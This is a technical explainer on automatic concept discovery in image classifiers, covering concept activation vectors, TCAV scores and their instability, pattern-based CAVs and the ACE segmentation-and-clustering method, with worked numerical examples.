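# Automatic discovery of the concepts a neural network uses: concept vectors, completeness scores and concept subspaces

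## Networks, activations and concepts as directions

Automatic concept discovery methods are used to find what a trained neural network has learned to detect in its inputs. A network that recognises police vans in photographs has millions of numerical weights and computes thousands of unlabelled intermediate numbers for each photograph, but it has no list of the features it depends on. Discovery methods search the intermediate numbers for patterns that correspond to things people can recognise, such as a wheel or a police logo, and then measure how far those patterns account for the network's predictions. Researchers have developed these methods mostly on image classifiers.

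### From a photograph to class scores

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns one number, called a class score or logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Many networks add a last step, the softmax, which rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, so people can read them as probabilities.

The classes usually come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs organized by the nouns in the dictionary WordNet. By August 2014 the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, but the name now mostly refers to a smaller task drawn from it. That task has 1,000 categories, none of them a subcategory of another, and one correct label per photograph (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). It uses 1,281,167 photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for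 testing (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the top-5 error of ImageNet contest winners (the share of photographs whose label is missing from the network's five best guesses) fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The classification track then closed, but ImageNet is still the most common benchmark in the field. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, such as one labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a keyboard and a desk. The best of the ten models tested named a correct class about 91% of the time. The label errors affect concept discovery because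 one of its main measures counts how often a prediction matches the label, so a correct prediction can be counted as wrong.

### Layers, patches and the head

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes the numbers from the layer before and produces new ones. One widely used example is VGG-16, which has 16 layers of weights and about 138 million weights (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). Its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. The first 13 layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small window (3 × 3 positions in VGG-16) over the grid and computes a set of weighted sums at each position, one for each of its channels. The network then replaces every negative result with zero. At five points along the way, a pooling step keeps only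 the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so the side of the grid shrinks from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The number of channels grows from 64 to 512.

This leaves a block of 7 × 7 × 512 numbers. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) treats this block as 49 lists of 512 numbers, one for each position on the grid. Each position corresponds to one patch of the photograph, and neighbouring patches overlap. If a patch contains the van's front wheel, its 512 numbers are the network's representation of that part of the picture. One photograph therefore provides 49 data points and fifty provide 2,450, which is one reason discovery methods can work with few images.

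The list of numbers that a layer produces is its activation, written φ(x) for an input x, or φ(xₜ) for patch number t. Everything after the chosen layer is the head, written h. In VGG-16 the head consists of three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input: two with 4,096 outputs each, then one with 1,000, the class scores. The whole model f is the two parts in sequence:

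f(x) = h(φ(x))

The split leaves the network as it was and only marks the place where a researcher looks in. (In the original papers the letters vary. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, for one, use h for the first part of the model and g for the head.)

Where to cut the network is a matter of judgement. Yeh and colleagues advise starting at the layer closest to the prediction and moving back until the concepts suit the user, since later layers hold more abstract properties and earlier layers more specific ones. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found some evidence for this ordering in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they trained simple classifiers to recognise properties from the activations of successive layers. Classifiers for colours were accurate at every layer,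 while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers.

### Dot products and linear classifiers

A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and also an arrow from the origin to that point. Most concept methods assume that a property such as "striped" corresponds to a direction in this space. They measure how strongly the direction is present in an activation with the dot product, which multiplies the activation and the direction entry by entry and adds up the results.

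Three channels are enough to see it work. Take the direction c = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1, and a patch with activation (3, 0, 4). The dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A second patch with activation (0, 5, 0) is just as long an arrow, but its dot product with c is 0, because it points at a right angle to c. In general

⟨φ(xₜ), c⟩ = |φ(xₜ)| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two arrows and c has length 1. A large value can therefore mean a close match in direction or simply a strong activation. Yeh and colleagues remove the ambiguity by scaling activations to length 1 as well. They also treat every value below a threshold as zero, on the ground that a low dot product tells us only that the patch is not close to the concept, and differences among low values carry no further meaning.

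A linear classifier consists of a direction w and a threshold. It computes ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b and outputs "yes" if the result is above zero. With w = c and b = −2, it accepts the first patch above (5 − 2 = 3) and rejects the second (0 − 2 = −2). The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to w. Training a linear classifier to separate two groups of activations therefore also produces a direction, and the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues are directions of this kind.

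The best argument for treating a property as a direction applies to the last layer. In many networks newer than VGG-16, the head only averages the activation over the grid and applies one linear layer, so each class score is a dot product with a weight vector, plus a constant. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, point out that such a head can use only what a linear boundary can separate, which makes linear concepts general enough at this layer. At an earlier layer, the argument no longer holds because non-linear steps follow, and the direction is a working assumption.

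A concept can correspond to several kinds of linear structure. The narrowest is a single channel. A looser option allows mixtures of channels but keeps the directions for different concepts at right angles to each other. Vielhaben and colleagues object that nothing in training enforces right angles, for example between the directions for different parts of the same animal. Without that restriction, a concept can be any direction. The most general option is a subspace, which contains several directions and all their weighted sums. "Wheel" might need a subspace if wheels seen from the side and from the front produce rather different activations.

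These objects represent a property but are not the property itself. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a concept as a function that gives each input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). It treats the vector or subspace in the network as a representation of the concept, which may hold more information than that single number.

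### Why researchers moved from pixels to concepts

Before concept-based methods, researchers usually explained a classifier's decision with a saliency map. To make one, they typically compute how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colour the pixels accordingly. The map shows where the important region is but, as Fel and colleagues put it, leaves out the "what". If it highlights the front of a van, the classifier could be responding to the wheel, the headlamps or the white paint. Each map also covers only one photograph, and the ears may be highlighted more in one cat picture than in another, so a viewer who wants to know how much ears matter for cats in general has to look through many maps and guess.

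Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people tell what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed in it as a caption. The caption always matched the class in some training sets and was often or always random in others. They then ran each network on pictures without captions to find out whether it depended on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They got the right answer 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test covered two kinds of map and two of the networks. It is good evidence against relying on those maps alone, but because participants saw no concept scores, it doesn't establish that people understand a network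 better through concepts.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, TCAV, tests a concept that a person supplies. The user collects example images (thirty from an image search were enough in one case), and the method measures how sensitive a class score is to what the examples have in common. The user can therefore test specific concepts, including ones that were never among the network's classes, such as the gender of the people in a photograph.

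The limits of this approach led to automatic discovery. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) object that there is no limit to the concepts one could test, that each needs hand-picked examples, and that people may not think of the right ones. Someone who tests "wheel" and "blue light" on a police van classifier won't learn from those tests that the logo matters more. Kůr and colleagues call testing chosen concepts "concept detection" and finding them automatically "concept discovery". Other authors, including Gupta and Narayanan (2024) in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, distinguish methods that need the user to define the concepts from methods that extract them from the model.

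Automatically discovered concepts have no names. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes the same problem in networks built from the start to predict through concepts: human labels give precise control, but without them users must interpret the concepts themselves. A discovered direction may not match anything a person would recognise. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that a concept is hard to define precisely, so they ask for three properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own and mean similar things to different people. They should resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other concepts. The concept should also be necessary for predicting the class correctly.

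Concept discovery is usually called "unsupervised" only because it uses no concept labels. The classifier under study has normally been trained on a million labelled photographs, and those labels influence its activations.

### Four jobs, and three meanings of "completeness"

Fel and colleagues observe that all these methods share two steps, extracting concepts and scoring their importance. We can divide the work further into four steps. First, a person or an algorithm gathers candidates, which may be whole images, pieces of images or patch activations. The method then represents each concept as a direction or a subspace, and scores how much it matters to a class. The last step is to check whether the concepts together are enough to account for the predictions, and early methods did little or none of this.

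| Method | Candidates | Representation | Importance | Sufficiency of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV, Kim and colleagues | Example images from a person | Direction from a linear classifier | TCAV score | No check |
| ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues | Segments cut from images of one class | Cluster of segments, then a direction as in TCAV | TCAV score | Accuracy as concepts are added to or removed from images |
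| Yeh and colleagues | Patch activations | Directions learned together | ConceptSHAP | Accuracy-based completeness |
| MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues | Patch activations | Subspaces | Share of the class score | Weight-based completeness |

These remain the methods to beat: *ConEx* (2026), which builds saliency maps out of automatically found concepts, still measures itself against ACE and MCD.

Concepts can be important to a network's prediction without being sufficient to explain it. Suppose a method returns "tyre", "hubcap" and "wheel arch" for the class "police van", and each one raises the class score. All three are important, but they aren't enough to tell a police van from a bus. Yeh and colleagues criticise TCAV and ACE because ten concepts with high scores may still be far from enough to understand the predictions.

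Researchers call a sufficient set of concepts "complete", but they use the word in three senses. Accuracy-based completeness, the measure of Yeh and colleagues, is the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that one can recover from the concept scores alone. Weight-based completeness, which MCD uses, is the share of the squared length of a class weight vector in the model's head that lies in the span of the concepts, that is, among their weighted sums. It does not take accuracy into account. Additive completeness means that the concepts' contributions to a prediction, plus a baseline, sum to the model's output. Kůr and colleagues distinguish additive completeness from what the concepts can recover, and they propose another variant to measure the latter by comparing the model's outputs instead of its accuracy.

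An explanation can account for the full class score even when its concepts are incomplete. When Vielhaben and colleagues explain a photograph of a police van, the contributions add up exactly to the class score, apart from the head's constant term, because they include a contribution from everything in the activation that the concepts leave out. The concepts' weight-based completeness is only 0.5.

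## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a network's activations that a linear classifier finds from example images. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs along with the TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score, which measures how often a small step along the CAV would raise a class score. ACE later reused both, so their weaknesses carry over to automatic discovery.

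### From example images to a score

To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", an analyst collects images of striped things and a second set of random images (ACE automates this step). The analyst runs both sets through the network and records each image's activation φ(x) at a chosen layer. For a convolutional layer, φ(x) is the whole grid of activations flattened into one vector. For example, the 7 × 7 × 512 block that VGG-16 passes to its head becomes a vector of 25,088 numbers per image. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The CAV, written v, is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary that points toward the concept side.

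The classifier's accuracy on images held back from training is a first check, because near-chance accuracy means that a flat boundary cannot pick out the concept in that layer. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that accuracy is usually 80–95%, and its main experiments use only CAVs with at least 90% accuracy.

High accuracy shows that the information is present in the layer, but the head may ignore it. Kim and colleagues therefore measure how the score for class k, written hₖ, responds to a tiny step along v:

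S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [hₖ(φ(x) + εv) − hₖ(φ(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(φ(x)) · v

Here ∇hₖ is the gradient of the class score, which lists the score's slope with respect to each number in the activation. S(x) is how sensitive the class score is to the concept for one image. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

A layer with only two numbers per image is enough to follow the calculation. Suppose two striped images have activations (5, 4) and (8, 1), and two random images have (1, 1) and (0, 2). The boundary with the widest margin runs midway between (5, 4) and (1, 1), at right angles to the line that joins them. That line has the direction (4, 3), so v = (0.8, 0.6). Now let the head compute the zebra score as h(a, b) = 4a − b². Its slopes are 4 and −2b, which gives S = 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2b = 3.2 − 1.2b. Five zebra photographs then give these values:

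| Zebra image | Activation | Zebra score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 12 | 3.2 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 7 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (4, 2) | 12 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (5, 3) | 11 | −0.4 |
| 5 | (6, 4) | 8 | −1.6 |

Three of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6.

The score can take values between 0 and 1 only because this head is nonlinear. With a purely linear head, the slopes are the same for every image, and so is S. The TCAV score of a single CAV is then exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave out the final convolutional layer of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer classifier, for this reason. This is a drawback because the layer just before a linear head is also where treating concepts as directions is easiest to justify.

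Any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, using the same concept images and a new random set each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value they expect from a direction with no consistent effect. They halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple testing. Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of CAVs trained to separate two random sets, so they don't have to assume that the neutral value is exactly 0.5. They train 30 CAVs per concept and require p < 0.01.

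With hundreds of runs, a t-test can detect a mean TCAV score as close to neutral as 0.52, so a concept that passes has a stable effect but not necessarily a large one. Every run also uses the same concept images, so the test can't measure how much the result would change with other photographs of stripes.

Kim and colleagues also describe a variant, the relative CAV, which uses images of other concepts in place of the random ones. For "striped", the negative set would contain dotted and meshed textures. The direction then represents what distinguishes stripes from those textures, which helps when concepts are closely related, such as brown and black hair.

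### Kim and colleagues' experiments

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs match the concepts they are named after. They sorted photographs by the angle between each activation and a CAV. With a CAV for "CEO", the top three images of stripes showed pinstripes, and with one for "model women", the top three images of neckties showed women wearing them.

They then applied TCAV to two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" scored higher than the other concepts tested. This agreed with earlier computer-generated pictures of what the network associates with dumbbells, which showed an arm holding the weight. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. The significance test rejected spurious CAVs that had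 given "dotted" a high score for zebras at one layer of GoogLeNet. These results are plausible, but they can't show that the scores are accurate, because nobody knows how important a concept such as stripes really is to GoogLeNet.

To supply that missing truth, Kim and colleagues used the four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Two of these networks also appeared in their test of saliency maps. The networks differed in the noise level p of their training captions. At p = 0.3, for example, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead of its class name. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions gave an approximate ground truth for how much it relied on the picture. For TCAV, they trained one CAV per class on the pictures and another on the captions, with the surrounding pixels shuffled.

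For cabs, all four networks used the picture more than the caption, and the TCAV score for the picture was high in all of them. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. The scores followed the approximate ground truth in both classes. This is the best evidence in the paper that TCAV measures how much a network uses a concept, though it comes from four small-scale cases with two very distinct concepts. The ground truth is also indirect, because a network that can classify a cab without its caption may still use the caption when there is one.

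Kim and colleagues examined a network that uses photographs of the retina to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. For level 1, aneurysms scored fairly high even though they point to a more severe level. This was consistent with the network's frequent error of grading level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. The weight on aneurysms is a reasonable explanation for the error, but Kim and colleagues didn't reduce it to see whether the error went away.

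### Signs, sizes and small steps

The TCAV score uses only the sign of S, so images 1 and 3 in the worked example count equally, although S is four times as large for image 1. A concept that raises every zebra score by a negligible amount would get the maximum score of 1.0. Kim and colleagues recognised that the score ignores the size of S and suggested that a different measure could include it.

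*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a measure. It replaces the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S is zero. The number α sets how steeply the curve rises, and a very large α brings back the original count. With α = 1, the five zebra images count as 1.00, 0.98, 0.79, 0.34 and 0.05, and the score is 0.63. Image 4, whose S is barely negative, now counts as 0.34 instead of 0.

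Even with smoothing, S is a first-order measure, so it describes only the effect of an infinitesimally small step along v. For image 3, S is 0.8, so a tiny step along v raises the zebra score, but a step of length 3 changes it by 0.8 × 3 − 0.36 × 9 = −0.84. A first-order score can also miss concepts that matter only in combination, as in the exclusive-or case that Yeh and colleagues use.

Gupta and Narayanan's survey describes a remedy by Schrouff and colleagues, who combine TCAV with integrated gradients. Their method adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline activation to φ(x), and multiplies the total by the distance the path covers in the direction of v. The baseline may be the activation of a plain grey image, or φ(x) with the concept's component removed. This method captures curvature that S misses, but its result depends on the baseline. The survey also describes Concept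 Gradients, which drops the assumption that the concept is linear. It trains a separate function to predict the concept and compares that function's slopes with those of the class score.

### Different random images, different scores

If the analyst in the worked example drew different random images, v might rotate by about five degrees to (0.85, 0.53). S for image 4 would then change sign, from −0.4 to 0.22, which would raise the TCAV score from 0.6 to 0.8. The smooth score would rise about half as much, from 0.63 to 0.74.

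Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis might give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that, under mild conditions and with the concept images fixed, the variance of the CAV (the sum of the variances of its entries) shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of S for a single image shrinks at the same rate. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often fell at first and then levelled off.

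The experiments tested this prediction with N between 10 and 300, using 50 CAVs at each value and repeating the whole procedure ten times. The models included image classifiers, a network that predicts income from census data, language models and models that combine images with text. In all of them, the CAVs varied less as N increased, at roughly the predicted rate, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about constant in most settings.

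Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this levelling-off mainly to borderline images, for which S is at or near zero. However precise v becomes, its small remaining error still determines whether S is positive or negative for these images. Strictly, this effect persists as N grows only if the limiting value of S is exactly zero. If the limit is merely close to zero, the sign of S settles once N is large enough, so some of the levelling-off may come from the range of N they tested.

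The recommended way to use random images depends on what the CAV is for. To get a stable direction, for example to correct a bias in the network, an analyst should use as many random images as possible in one run. To get a stable TCAV score, the analyst should split the images into s smaller sets, train a CAV on each and average the scores, because the variance of the average falls as 1/s.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second recommendation. Splitting a fixed number of images makes each CAV noisier, so they propose training a single CAV on all the images and using the smooth score. The two proposals are similar, because averaging an image's yes-or-no result over many noisy CAVs gives the share of CAVs for which S is positive, and that share already rises smoothly with the underlying sensitivity. Assuming normally distributed CAVs, they derive an α for which the smooth score matches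 the averaged score's mean, has no more variance, and requires training only one CAV. Another choice of α gives the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. Averaging over several runs is still sensible for an analyst who wants to keep the original sign count.

Even with more random images, the analyst must still choose which set of images to draw them from. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, point out that CAVs can depend strongly on this rather arbitrary choice. Nicolson and colleagues found a clear example when they trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and tested it for 12 features that dermatologists look for. The classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50–65% accurate with random skin images as negatives. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, but concepts with opposite meanings,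 such as regular and irregular blood vessels, then often had the most similar CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the opposite concepts shared negative images.

They concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores. Yet many of the scores agreed across layers, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. This weakens the retinopathy result as evidence for TCAV, since scores can match medical knowledge even when the CAVs don't represent the intended concepts.

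### Layers and correlated concepts

Each CAV belongs to one layer, which the analyst has to choose. Nicolson and colleagues call CAVs from two layers consistent if, for every input, adding the first CAV to the earlier layer's activation has the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's activation. They proved that this is possible only if the function between the layers is a linear function plus a periodic one whose value doesn't change when the first CAV is added to its input.

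ReLU, the common step that replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why ordinary networks fail this condition. Suppose a CAV lowers one entry of the activation by 2. If the entry was 5, the next layer receives 3 instead of 5, a change of −2. If it was 1, the next layer receives 0 instead of 1, a change of −1. If it was already negative, the next layer receives 0 either way. The change depends on the starting activation, so no single vector in the later layer can match all three cases.

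The choice of layer can affect conclusions about a class. In Elements, Nicolson and colleagues' dataset of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. The classifiers used to obtain the CAVs were more than 93% accurate at both layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no clear effect at earlier ones.

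A consistency score measures how far the layers agree about a concept. It is 1 when all layers put the concept on the same side of neutral and 0 when they are evenly split. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ImageNet, where the test covered six classes and 16 concepts. The layers were evenly split in 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ImageNet, but 23% and 14% of cases, respectively, scored 0.5 or lower.

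Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers and reporting all the results. *GCAV* (2025) instead combines the CAVs from different layers into one global CAV. In one test on GoogLeNet, an attack altered the example images for "dotted" and raised that concept's TCAV score for zebras at one layer from 0.52 to 0.96. The mean score across layers rose by 62% with ordinary CAVs and by 43% with the global CAV, so the global CAV was harder to manipulate. However, a single direction may hide real differences between layers. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that CAVs from different layers represent different components of a concept. If so, contradictory scores could each be correct for their own layer.

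Correlated concepts create a different problem, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained two networks to detect striped triangles, one on images in which colour and shape were independent and the other on images in which triangles were the only red shapes. Only "striped" and "triangle" scored high at several layers of the first network, but "red" also scored high in the second. The second network is unlikely to have relied on red, since triangles could be any colour and it found all 2,374 striped triangles in 5,000 test images. "Red" scored high because its CAV pointed partly towards triangles.

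Similarity between CAVs can reveal such overlaps, so Nicolson and colleagues advise comparing all pairs of CAVs before interpreting any score. This comparison can't separate the two concepts, however. Gupta and Narayanan describe the causal concept effect, a method by Goyal and colleagues that is meant to do so. It compares the network's average output for images generated with and without the concept, while everything else stays the same. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a network that tells vertical from horizontal bars in a data set where colour always goes with orientation. TCAV gives colour a high score even if the network uses only orientation. The causal method can distinguish the two, but only if someone can generate realistic images in which colour alone changes.

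CAVs can also encode position, because the activation covers the whole grid. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV may stand for "stripes on the left". An analyst can check this by computing the length of the CAV's entries at each grid position. Roughly equal lengths suggest that the CAV doesn't depend on position. Nicolson and colleagues also used position-dependent CAVs to show that a network had learned that position mattered for a class defined as striped triangles on the left. "Striped left" scored high for this class, while "striped right" often did not differ from neutral.

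### The separating direction and the encoding direction

Analysts sometimes try to keep other concepts out of a CAV by taking both sets of images from the same class. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that other features can influence the classifier's boundary even when they are equally common in both sets. The usual reasoning, given in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), is that they should not. But the direction that best separates the two sets may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation, even when everything else is balanced.

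Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to an activation, and brightness adds the same amount to both of its numbers. Three plain images of increasing brightness have activations (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4). Three striped images with the same brightness levels have (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). The first number can't separate the groups by itself, because brightness changes it more than stripes do. The difference between the two numbers does separate them, since it is always 0 for plain images and 1 for striped ones. The classifier with the widest margin therefore has the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is 45 degrees away from the direction stripes add. Its second entry is negative only to cancel the effect of brightness.

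This can reverse a TCAV result. If the head computes the zebra score as a + 2b, adding stripes raises it by 1. But S along the classifier's direction is 0.71 × 1 − 0.71 × 2 = −0.71, so the TCAV score is 0 when it should be 1.

Pahde and colleagues call the classifier's direction a filter and propose a pattern-based CAV instead. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activation. They reverse this and use regression to predict each entry of the activation from the label. With yes-or-no labels, the solution is the mean activation of the concept images minus that of the other images. In the example, this is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), which is exactly what stripes add. Brightness cancels out because its average is the same in both groups.

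The pattern also behaves better when the entries of the activation have different scales. If one entry becomes a thousand times larger, the concept's effect on that entry and the pattern's value there both grow a thousandfold. But an unpenalised logistic regression gives the entry a weight a thousand times smaller, because a smaller weight is now enough to separate the groups.

To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and used artificial birds with exchangeable parts. The change in activation between two versions of the same image gave the true direction of the concept. At all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and for all three data sets, the pattern was closer to this true direction than the direction from a support vector machine was. Most analysts use this kind of classifier for CAVs. As expected,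 the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

They also compared TCAV scores on the artificial birds, where one part defined each class and the network had to use it. They measured how far each score was from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance of 0.5 in VGG-16 and in EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network, while classifier-based CAVs fell short. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. This measure is lenient because a TCAV score of 0, which would mean that the defining part counts against its own class, is just as far from 0.5 as a score of 1.

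A stronger test is to use the direction to change the network. Pahde and colleagues retrained VGG-16 with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV for the timestamp. Before the correction, 62% of the relevance in its explanation maps fell on the timestamp. Classifier-based CAVs reduced this to between 54% and 60%, and the pattern reduced it to 26%. The advantage was much smaller in the other two networks, where the pattern reduced the share from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

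It is less clear how much the two kinds of CAV differ in practice. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different ways of computing CAVs gave very similar directions. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) may explain why, as they show that ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, produces nearly the same direction as the difference of means when the penalty is strong and the two sets are equally large. A strong penalty keeps the method from using one entry to cancel another, so the gap between filter and pattern depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which analysts rarely report.

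Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend the difference of means for stability, since it gave the least variable CAVs for a given amount of computing time. It needs no tuning and, by an estimate they cite, takes about 1/46 as long as logistic regression. However, it cancels only features that are unrelated to the concept. If most of the striped images were also brighter than the plain ones, the difference of means would include brightness, so the method does not solve entanglement. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work, and they still recommend ordinary classifiers for detecting whether a concept is present in an image.

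## Finding concepts by segmenting and clustering images (ACE)

TCAV requires a person to supply example images. ACE (automated concept-based explanation) instead cuts photographs of one class into pieces, groups the pieces that produce similar activations, and passes each group to TCAV as a set of concept examples.

Ghorbani and colleagues designed each step to achieve one of their three aims for a concept. Cutting images into segments is for meaningfulness, grouping the segments is for coherency (similar examples), and TCAV is for importance. A conference reviewer of their paper called the aims ill-defined. For example, "car" is a meaningful concept, but it may fail on coherency because two cars can look very different.

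The TCAV score also does not fully measure the third aim, because a concept can raise the class score, and so get a high TCAV score, without being necessary for a correct prediction.

### From photographs to scored clusters

ACE starts with 50 random training photographs of a class, such as "police van", and divides each one into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The algorithm that does this, SLIC, spreads starting points evenly over the picture, assigns each pixel to the closest point nearby, moves each point to the average of its pixels, and repeats. "Closest" combines colour and position:

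D² = (difference in colour)² + (m/s)² × (distance in pixels)²

Here s is the spacing of the starting points, and the compactness m sets how much position counts. A high m gives squarish segments, while a low m gives segments that follow the edges in the image.

ACE runs SLIC three times on each photograph, to get about 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse segments can contain whole objects, and the finer ones contain parts and textures. Fifty photographs yield up to about 7,250 overlapping segments. Neural networks can segment images more accurately, but Ghorbani and colleagues preferred superpixel methods like SLIC because they are fast and work at any resolution. They accepted that some segments would be meaningless or mix several things.

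The classifier, Inception-V3, accepts only images of a fixed size. ACE fills the area around each segment with grey (pixel value 117.5, which the network treats as zero) and stretches the result to full size without preserving its proportions. Stretching a segment 60 pixels wide and 40 high to 299 × 299 makes it five times as wide and seven and a half times as high, so a circle in it becomes an upright oval.

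ACE then records each segment's activation φ(x) at "mixed_8", a late layer of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and found that this one best balanced the grouping of textures and colours with the grouping of objects. They rely on earlier research showing that the straight-line distance between two late-layer activations is a good measure of how similar two images look to people.

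K-means clustering sorts the activations into K groups, and ACE uses K = 25. The algorithm starts with K provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its activations, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every segment ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it resembles no other segment. Suppose three tyre segments have activations (1, 8), (2, 10) and (3, 9), some logo segments lie around (9, 1), and a single piece of grass has (6, 9). The grass is 4 away from the mean of the tyres, (2, 9), and about 8.5 away from the logos, so it joins the tyres and moves that cluster's centre to (3, 9).

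To remove such strays, ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. In the example, the grass is now 3 from the centre and every tyre is within 2.3, so the grass would be removed first. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried clustering methods that don't need a preset number of clusters. One of them, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they then merged. They report that k-means gave the best results but give no figures.

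ACE next drops whole clusters that are rare or small. A cluster survives if it meets any of three conditions:

- Its segments come from more than half of the 50 photographs.
- They come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more than 50 of them.
- There are more than 100 of them.

The appendix describes trimming each cluster to 40 segments before it describes these rules, but a trimmed cluster could never have more than 50 segments. The size conditions only make sense if ACE counts the segments before trimming.

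For each surviving cluster, ACE trains CAVs to separate its segments from random photographs and computes the TCAV score. *ACE*, the code's documentation (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), recommends more than 20 sets of random photographs per concept and uses 40 in its example. For police vans, the tyre and the police logo were among the most important concepts, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant.

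### Tests with people

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 random ImageNet classes and tested the coherency of its concepts by asking 30 participants to pick the odd one out of six images. Participants were right 99% of the time on 15 questions based on ACE's concepts and 97% of the time on 15 based on hand-labelled concepts. Guessing would be right 17% of the time. Both results are too close to the maximum to show which kind of concept is more coherent.

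Thirty participants were shown four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose which group was more meaningful. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers.

In one case, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The participants clearly saw something similar in the segments, but a user would still be unsure whether the network responds to faces or to whole people.

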